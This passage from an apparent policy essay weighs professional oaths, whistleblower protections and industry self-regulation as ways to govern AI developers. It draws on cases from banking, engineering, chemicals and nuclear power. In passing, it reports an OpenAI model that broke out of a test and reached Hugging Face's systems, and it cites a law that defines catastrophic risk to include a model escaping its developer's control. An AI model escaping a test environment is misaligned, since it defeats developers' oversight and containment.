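| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, with an acknowledgement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

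Average compliance was higher with each of the 21 oaths than with no oath, and the difference was statistically significant for ten of them. The most effective oath named the exact act in which people might cheat, and it cut the tax lost by almost half. Solemn language and appeals to trust or good character had very little effect. Neither the researchers nor the outside experts they asked for predictions had expected this.

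After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues found that none of the elaborate oaths worked better than the plain promise of honesty in the second row, though specific wording may still matter. Making people retype the oath had little effect overall, but the most specific oath raised compliance by 12.6 percentage points when people typed it out and by 5 points when they ticked a box. People were slightly more honest if they took the oath just before reporting their income than before the sorting task.

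The average effect across all the oaths was 0.09 standard deviations, which is small. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results estimated it at 0.27, or as little as 0.14 after adjusting for unpublished failed experiments. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers a series of experiments in several countries, gives a similar figure of 0.13, though in one experiment the oath made people less honest.

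Some individual studies have found larger effects. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a signed oath to tell the truth reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41% among people training for management, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

None of this closely resembles a developer's situation. The average participant in the tax game could gain only about 17p by cheating as much as possible, and no boss wanted them to cheat. They took the oath minutes before they had the chance to cheat, while a developer who swears one at graduation might not need it for ten years. The researchers say it is an open question how long the effect lasts. Other studies have tested honesty pledges on real taxpayers, exam candidates and insurance customers, and have found mixed or null results.

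### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has gone furthest in using an oath to influence behaviour in a profession. Trust in its banks collapsed after the financial crisis, and from 2013 the government required senior people in finance to swear to act with integrity. Since 2015 everyone who works for a Dutch bank has had to take the oath. Among other things, they promise to make the customer's interests central when weighing the interests of customers, shareholders, colleagues and society.

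Loonen and Rutgers (2016), in *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, objected that the government had no empirical study to support a measure as drastic as the bankers' oath. They questioned about 800 people in the industry, and DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports that two-thirds of those who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

What people say about an oath may not reliably predict how they behave under it. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each shopper asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings. Interest on loans was much higher than on savings, and the savings would have covered the car and left an adequate reserve, so a good adviser would have discouraged the loan.

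In a third of the visits the shopper simply described the situation. In another third, the shopper first asked what the bankers' oath was for. In the rest, the shopper complained that their own bank cared mostly about profit and asked how this one protected its customers. The reported percentages work out as follows, with 67 advisers in each group:

| How the customer began | Favoured the loan | Favoured neither | Favoured savings |
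|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 31 | 3 | 33 |
| Asked how the bank protects customers | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| Asked about the oath | 20 | 12 | 35 |

Asking about the oath reduced the share of advisers who pushed the loan from 46% to 30%. That is a large effect for one question, and these were real advisers who did not know anyone was studying them. But most of the change came from advisers who stopped making a specific recommendation. The number who gave the better advice, to use the savings, rose only from 33 to 35, and the average strength of the advice did not change significantly.

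Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than remind advisers of the customer's interests, because only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect. That conclusion seems too strong, since the results of the two reminders differed by only four advisers.

The study also didn't test whether the oath itself works, because every adviser had sworn it. It measured the effect of a reminder. Whatever effect the oath had by itself, nearly half of the advisers still pushed an unnecessary loan when nobody mentioned it. The question may also have worked by making the customer seem well informed and likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study in which customers who appeared more sophisticated got better advice.

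Since April 2015, the law has required Dutch banks to place their staff under an independent disciplinary body. Its director can drop a complaint, offer a settlement or take the case to a disciplinary committee, which can reprimand or fine an employee or bar them from banking for up to three years. Banks can check a register of disciplined staff.

Few bank employees go through disciplinary proceedings. For *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers*, Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024) tried to survey everyone whose proceedings had finished in 2022 or 2023. There were only 71 such people in a sector that employs tens of thousands. The low number could mean that bankers behave well or that misconduct rarely comes to light. Either way, an ordinary adviser is unlikely to know anyone who has faced the committee.

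The original aim was to restore public trust, and the oath looks even weaker at that. In a laboratory market simulating dealings between advisers and investors, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) found that an oath was neither necessary nor sufficient for investors to trust an adviser. Investors relied on how the adviser had treated them.

Researchers should be able to separate the effect of the oath from the effect of the penalty. Staff at Dutch insurers and pension funds also swear an oath, but the law attaches a disciplinary scheme only to the bankers' oath. Researchers could send the same mystery shoppers to both groups. They could also study Belgium. The Brussels Times' *Belgian bankers must now take integrity oath* reports that directors and executives there had to swear first and that other bank employees followed from 15 July 2026. The Belgian regulator, the FSMA, investigates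 complaints against them.

### Oaths for AI developers

People who propose an oath for AI developers usually draw on medicine. In 2021 Siafakas, a lung specialist at the University of Crete, published *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, which offers an oath for students to swear at graduation or on receiving a licence. They would promise to make AI beneficial for humanity, to use it to improve space travel, never to use it for lethal weapons, and to prevent professional misconduct "even if my life is in danger".

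Siafakas believes that people who take an oath will most likely feel bound by it, but two-thirds of the Dutch bankers did not feel bound by theirs. He admits that oaths do not always work, since the Hippocratic Oath did not prevent Nazi medical crimes or the Tuskegee study. He therefore suggests adding penalties, such as losing the right to work in AI, along with ethics committees and regulators who can influence funding. These measures would probably affect behavior more than the oath would.

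Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, drafted a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, after watching her son recite the doctors' oath at medical school. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes no penalty for breaking the oath, but some of the pledges are more definite. Engineers would promise to disclose the sources of their training data and not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Taken literally, the second promise would stop an engineer from helping to publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can reverse their release. Many developers would refuse to make that promise, which at least suggests that it means something.

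The Oxford Oath comes from OCTAI, a University of Oxford group that works on theology and AI. OCTAI planned an invitation-only workshop to write a "theologically-informed professional commitment" that secular developers could also accept. Most of the participants it lists are theologians or philosophers, and none works for a frontier developer. That would have worried Whitby, who wanted people working directly on AI to write the codes. The organisers plan to try the oath with developers in industry and keep asking how well it works in practice, but they mention no way of enforcing it.

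All three proposals lean towards the solemn, general kind of promise that did poorly in the tax game. The evidence is limited, but it favours a plainer promise that names a particular act and that people make at the moment when they might break it. They should repeat it each time, since even sworn bankers seemed to need a reminder. Somebody should be able to check whether they kept it and punish them if they didn't.

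For the engineer with the failed pathogen test, that might mean typing out a statement at the end of every safety report: "I ran all the questions in the agreed test, and this report includes every result." An investigator could check this statement against the test records, which wouldn't be possible with a promise to benefit humanity. But the statement covers only honesty about the test, and her managers would still decide whether to release the model.

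### Engineers who see the problem and keep quiet

In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) dispute the assumption behind most codes and oaths that developers do harm because they don't notice it or don't care enough. They analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities, and found the same pattern in every participant, whatever their experience or speciality. The engineers knew about the harms that AI could do and often wanted to work responsibly, but they could not turn this into different decisions. One said that the concerns were all valid but that "none of them get raised".

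The engineers described several obstacles. Many worked on one layer of a system, far from the people who would use it, and did not feel responsible for the outcome. Mittelstadt had raised the same concern in 2019, citing research that found professionals behave less ethically when they are distant from potential victims. The engineers also said that companies handed ethical questions over to software tools and checklists, so people filled in forms instead of thinking about the problem. Managers rewarded speed over care, they said, and commercial pressure wore down people's good intentions over the years.

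The last obstacle was that companies asked engineers to make ethical judgements for which they had no training. This seems to conflict with Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, who conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem. Both claims can be true if training is necessary but useless without changes to incentives, which is probably the case. An engineer who has learned to recognise a biased hiring tool still needs time to test it and a manager who will accept the result.

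Interviews have a weakness here, because few people will tell a researcher that they noticed a harm and did not care, and it is more comfortable to blame the company. Some engineers do seem to need persuading, since two-fifths of the professional developers who faced the Volkswagen dilemma said they would write the cheating software, even though no real employer was pressuring them.

A better-written code would change little for engineers who don't raise concerns. They already agree with what it would require, but they have decided, perhaps correctly, that speaking up would hurt them and achieve nothing. A code could change their minds if it protected engineers who spoke up or required someone to answer them.

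## Can developers act on a code against their employer's wishes?

A developer who thinks her employer is about to do something dangerous can object internally, refuse to do the work, resign, report the matter to a regulator or tell the public. A code may ask her to do any of these, but whether she can bear the consequences depends mostly on employment law.

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. No general law protects employees who object to a manager, but some states, including California, protect those who refuse to do work that would break the law. Developers can resign, but they lose their salary and sometimes shares, and a contract may stop them from speaking out afterwards. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking to the government or a manager, and those who go straight to a newspaper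 usually have less protection.

### Three engineers and a railway

Holger Hjortsvang was a systems engineer at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which was building a railway around San Francisco with automatic train control. In April 1969 he began warning his managers about the control system. He wrote five memos, one of which predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar warnings, and his managers told him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought BART was supervising the installation and testing badly. Unger reports in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that none of them got a serious response.

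In late 1971 the three engineers bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix went public, which Hjortsvang later described to the journalist Gordon Friedlander as the worst outcome. In February 1972 the board heard the criticisms at a public meeting and backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management then identified the three and told them to resign or be fired. They refused to resign, and BART dismissed them in early March without giving written reasons.

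Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had telephoned its president just before the board meeting. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent a report to the state senate. The legislature's inquiry and several other studies broadly confirmed what the engineers had said. In October 1972, three weeks after BART carried its first passengers, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people.

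None of this got the engineers their jobs back. BART's top managers declined to meet the society, which considered going to court for the three but never did. The engineers sued for $885,000 themselves. In January 1975 the IEEE, of which Hjortsvang was a senior member, filed a brief supporting them. The IEEE asked the court to rule that every engineer's contract includes an unwritten term that he will protect public safety, so that an employer who dismisses him for doing so breaks the contract. Such a ruling would have given the public-safety duty in professional codes some force against employers without new legislation.

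The court never ruled on it. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000, which the engineers accepted. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. In 1978 they received the IEEE's first award for public service in this field, a certificate and $750 each.

### The night before the Challenger launch

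Roger Boisjoly, unlike the BART engineers, kept to the chain of command until after the Challenger disaster. He worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, and studied the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' segments. Six months before the launch, he warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026). He had seen how much hot gas escaped past the seals on the coldest previous launch, when they were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast low for the night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was 18°F (−8°C).

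Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes the telephone conference that evening. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and the vice-president responsible for the boosters supported them. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Another NASA official called the data inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line.

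The general manager, Jerry Mason, said, "We have to make a management decision." Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, made their case with a sketch and photographs until they realised nobody was listening. Mason told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

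Boisjoly had followed his profession's code. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, he quotes a rule from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that members should tell an employer what consequences to expect if it overrules their judgement. The rule included no further step for him to take once the managers had heard him and voted.

Appealing to more senior officials might well have worked. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objections, and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had. Hardy's remark also shows that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by withholding its approval. But a vice-president signed the approval, and the engineers had no say in it. This is a strong argument for requiring a signature from someone who could lose a licence over it.

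After the disaster, Boisjoly gave the commission his memos. In his account, *Post-Disaster Treatment* (Online Ethics Center), a senior executive rebuked him for disclosing the company's internal problems and secretly ordered colleagues to keep him away from NASA. He went on sick leave in July 1986, never returned, and later lived on disability pay at 60% of his salary.

Boisjoly also sued Morton Thiokol, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed his claims in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988). The judge wrote that even if Thiokol had threatened his job and discredited him, this was "certainly not desirable behavior" but not outrageous enough for him to win damages for emotional distress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its prize for scientific freedom and responsibility.

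### The IEEE's retreat

Professional bodies could investigate, advise a court and hand out prizes, but they could not make an employer take an engineer back. After BART, the IEEE set up a procedure in 1978 to support members whose jobs were at risk because they had followed its code, and in 1996 it opened an ethics hotline. *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, a 2017 IEEE Spectrum article by former committee members and other volunteers, reports that the leadership closed the hotline after about a year. In 2005 the board formally barred the ethics committee from supporting members in disputes with their employers.

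The volunteers wanted these services back, so their account gives only one side. They say the IEEE never published its reasons for ending them. One of the volunteers suggested a possible reason in *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a submission on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. In all three major cases the IEEE had supported, the employer had fired the engineer before help arrived. The IEEE's members also include managers, who may not have wanted their own society to take sides against them.

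### Google's staff and Project Maven

Employees who are hard to replace can also protect themselves by acting together. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

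The protest worked without a whistleblower law or an enforceable code, but the victory was limited. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, replacing Google much as a company can replace a single developer who refuses. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. The company had clearly become less willing to give way, although occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter.

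### OpenAI's exit terms

Resigning normally frees people to talk, which is why OpenAI's exit terms caused an outcry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

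That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Where no such process existed, they wanted to be free to tell the public.

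Later cases have been harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and as Sayidali and colleagues point out, neither can coworkers who are thinking of speaking up. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned as OpenAI's head of robotics over its agreement with the Pentagon, but the company had already signed it.

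### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, is the first American statute to address the problem the open letter described. The EU's general whistleblower directive, from 2019, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Congress is considering a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
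|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, but only safety staff for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of the law, or a risk of catastrophe | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of the law, or a "substantial and specific" danger |
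| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Managers, the Justice Department or Congress |

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that people can rarely estimate a new risk so precisely, and that the definition would exclude a danger to 49 people. New York protects people who report a danger to even one person.

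The law also leaves unclear who counts as safety staff. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, which could mean a large part of the company or one small team. Contractors do much of the safety testing at AI companies, but legislators removed them from the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the law.

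SB 53 is stronger on proof, the point on which the January dismissal is so unclear. Once an employee shows that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also grant her temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee.

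The engineer with the failed pathogen test would be fairly well placed to report her company in California. She tests for dangerous knowledge, so she almost certainly counts as safety staff. If her company is large and its published safety framework includes the limit her model exceeded, releasing the model without safeguards would break the law, and any employee could report that without having to estimate deaths. If the chief executive raises the limit on Thursday, the company must publish a justification, and she can report it if it doesn't. The largest companies must also give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

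Her report still might not stop Monday's release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large company that breaks its own framework, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to act on a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. The public also doesn't know how many people have used the new protections, since the attorney general's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

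The European directive covers more people, including relatives who might face retaliation over a report. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. However, it covers only breaches of EU law, not every serious danger, and it works through member states' employment laws. It therefore helps a developer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, where many of the decisions are made.

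The federal bill would fill the largest gap in American law by letting employees report a serious danger without identifying a violation or predicting 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing federal law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand. SB 53 probably would not have protected her unless she had reason to expect a catastrophe.

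Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* counts 22 groups that wrote to support it, but as of June 2026 LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the bill was referred to a committee. That month the two senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, has its own whistleblower section, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, California's developers could lose some of the protection they have just gained.

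### Secrets, false alarms and activism

Companies have good reasons to worry about employees' disclosures. A frontier model is worth billions of dollars to competitors, and details of how it failed a pathogen test might help someone misuse it. These are strong reasons not to publish such material, but much weaker reasons not to show it to an official. California exempts whistleblowers' reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The signatories of the open letter also accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. However, the public can't see whether anyone acted on a confidential report, and officials may lack the expertise to judge it.

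Employees can also be wrong. Most see only part of a system, and famous cases are a biased sample because few people write about warnings that came to nothing. Whistleblower laws usually protect reasonable beliefs, even mistaken ones. A stricter test would have excluded Boisjoly, who couldn't quantify his concerns, though NASA asked him to several times, because he had been trying to get more data since October. A mistaken report takes up some of investigators' time and may cause a delay, which seems acceptable when the alternative could be a disaster.

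The objection about activism is stronger. Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, complained that Google's staff ignored the lives it might save. An elected government wanted the work done, and a few thousand well-paid, unelected engineers made it harder. Google's managers answer to shareholders rather than voters, so their authority over military policy is not much better than the engineers', but they are at least responsible for the company's contracts.

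The dispute over Project Maven was about what AI should be used for, and a professional code is unlikely to settle that. A developer should be able to ask for other work, but there seems to be little reason for the law to guarantee a job to everyone who dislikes a lawful contract. Reporting a danger is different because it leaves the decision with the people in charge. The BART engineers gave information to a member of the board, which considered it and voted against them.

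## When has an industry policed itself well?

When a developer reports a danger, her company still decides what to do, and it may fear that a rival will profit from any delay. That fear should go away if the whole industry accepts and enforces the same rules. Several dangerous industries have tried this. Nuclear power's safety record improved greatly, but when two governments asked makers of nanomaterials to report what they produced, very few did.

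These industries are not a random sample, because researchers tend to study the ones that had a disaster or set up an ambitious programme. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes. Accidents also become rarer for reasons unrelated to self-regulation, such as better equipment. Comparing these industries can therefore only suggest what helps.

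### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so one company's accident could damage the reputation of more careful companies.

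In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

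King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

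The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than their size and business would predict. Once in the programme, they improved no faster than non-members. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That stricter test was limited, because it could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left after 1990. There is fairly good evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement down.

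The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have published an accurate and very flattering graph. But only companies outside the programme sped up their cuts after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing activists' attention to companies that had not joined.

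A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered more years and did more to correct for the tendency of dirtier companies to join. It looked at 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that members' plants put out 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have under owners outside the programme. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

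The results for accidents are much more favourable. Over the same years, Responsible Care seems to have made accidents at members' plants less likely. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year. The higher estimate would mean that the programme prevented more than two-thirds of the accidents that would otherwise have happened at those plants.

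One explanation is that companies worked on the harms that threatened their shared reputation. An explosion makes the news, embarrasses every chemical company and may destroy the owner's factory, while releasing slightly too much solvent every day has none of these effects.

### Who joins, and what outside certification added

A company with a poor record has good reasons to join a programme like Responsible Care. Membership makes it look like its cleaner competitors, and in a lawsuit it can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts companies with poor records, and moral hazard when companies make less effort once they are members.

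The threat of expulsion should discourage polluters from joining an industry's self-regulation programme. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies tended to join one programme, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members who broke the rules. This fits the theory, but four programmes in different industries will differ in many other ways, so expulsion may not explain the result.

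The chemical industry took the criticism seriously. According to King's Tuck School of Business paper, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the association changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside checks and designed a system for disciplining members. King was hopeful about these reforms. His newer research had found that members were more likely than before to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

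Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, so economists could compare members with non-members before and after the change. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found a similar result for emissions at 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019).

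These results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough to fix self-regulation. The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. Nash describes the optional reviews that came before compulsory certification, in which a reviewer would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but would not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the resulting report and decided who could see it. The compulsory certificates also covered management systems, so a plant could presumably pass without reducing its emissions.

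Chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, were much more willing to expel members. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety, and distributors grew tired of a different inspection from every supplier, so their association introduced a common outside audit. Nash reports that the association ended three memberships in 1995, and nine more when companies refused the on-site inspections it voted for in 1998.

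Distributors put up with this because the manufacturers could stop doing business with them. Nash thinks codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners. But she had no measurements of whether the distributors became safer, and their association kept the names of the expelled companies secret.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a working American reactor joined.

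INPO inspects plants in person. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that the inspection teams include employees from other companies' plants, who can spot flaws that the plant's staff have stopped noticing and take good ideas home. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected all 104 American reactors, run by 26 companies, every 24 months.

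After inspecting a nuclear plant, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades but reveals them at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. The head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know its grade and have reason to be angry, because another meltdown anywhere could close their reactors too. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

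Besides avoiding embarrassment, the companies have a financial reason to earn good grades. The insurer they jointly own to cover damage to their plants requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Insurance against harm to the public probably adds less pressure. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that private insurers offer policies of only $500 million, which is small compared with the cost of a serious accident.

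INPO cannot close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. They quote Rees, who calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without lasting improvement. In 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, which left its reactors earning nothing. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two top executives left within months.

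The industry's figures improved substantially. In 1980, a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year. By 2000, this happened less than once. Workers' total radiation dose at an average reactor fell by about 90% between 1980 and 2010. Reactors also became more reliable, producing 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

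It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies trained their operators on better simulators. When states began to deregulate electricity in the 1990s, owners also had more to gain from keeping their reactors running without interruption. Every company belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they did in the chemical industry.

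The inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion, which had been going on for years.

### Why the oil industry's trade body could not do the same

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It concluded in 2011 that government regulation needed major reform but would not be enough alone, and that the industry should also police itself. It suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model.

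Part of the evidence was a comparison of death rates in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore oil and gas workers was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The danger of the work can't easily explain a gap that large, so the commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation.

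The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, was the obvious candidate to run a body like INPO because it had technical expertise and the Interior Department had often turned its recommended practices into federal rules. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and safety rules cost its members money. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. Because the government relied on those standards, their weakness also made federal regulation less effective.

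API did especially serious damage by opposing, for years, a federal plan to make every offshore company run a complete safety management system. Many of the same companies already worked under such a system in the North Sea, where Britain had introduced one after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The United States made these systems compulsory in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

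The nuclear industry avoids this conflict by having a separate organisation do its lobbying. INPO can tell a chief executive that a plant is badly run without also having to argue in Congress for fewer rules.

Copying INPO would have been difficult even without API. *Safety First* points out that oil rigs work in more varied conditions than reactors and use a wider range of technology, which would make them harder for inspectors to compare. The industry might also need an exemption from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can act together. Oil companies also contract out some of their drilling work. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon's well, but Transocean ran the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement, which had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. A body made up only of oil companies would not have covered many of the people who made the mistakes.

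BP's record also shows why inspectors should not rely on the figures a company chooses to report. BP said its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Federal investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding everyday injuries, while neglecting hazards that can destroy a plant.

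The oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. The National Academies later judged that the reforms since the spill, including the centre, a new federal regulator and better training, had together reduced the industry's risks but were still incomplete. That judgement covers the government's changes as well as the industry's, so we can't use it to determine whether the centre works.

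### Asking nanomaterial makers to come forward

Nanomaterials contain particles so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in larger pieces. By the mid-2000s companies were putting them into sunscreens, coatings and electronics, and regulators did not know which materials were on the market or how toxic they were. Collingridge thought a technology would be easiest to control at this stage. Two governments began by asking companies for information.

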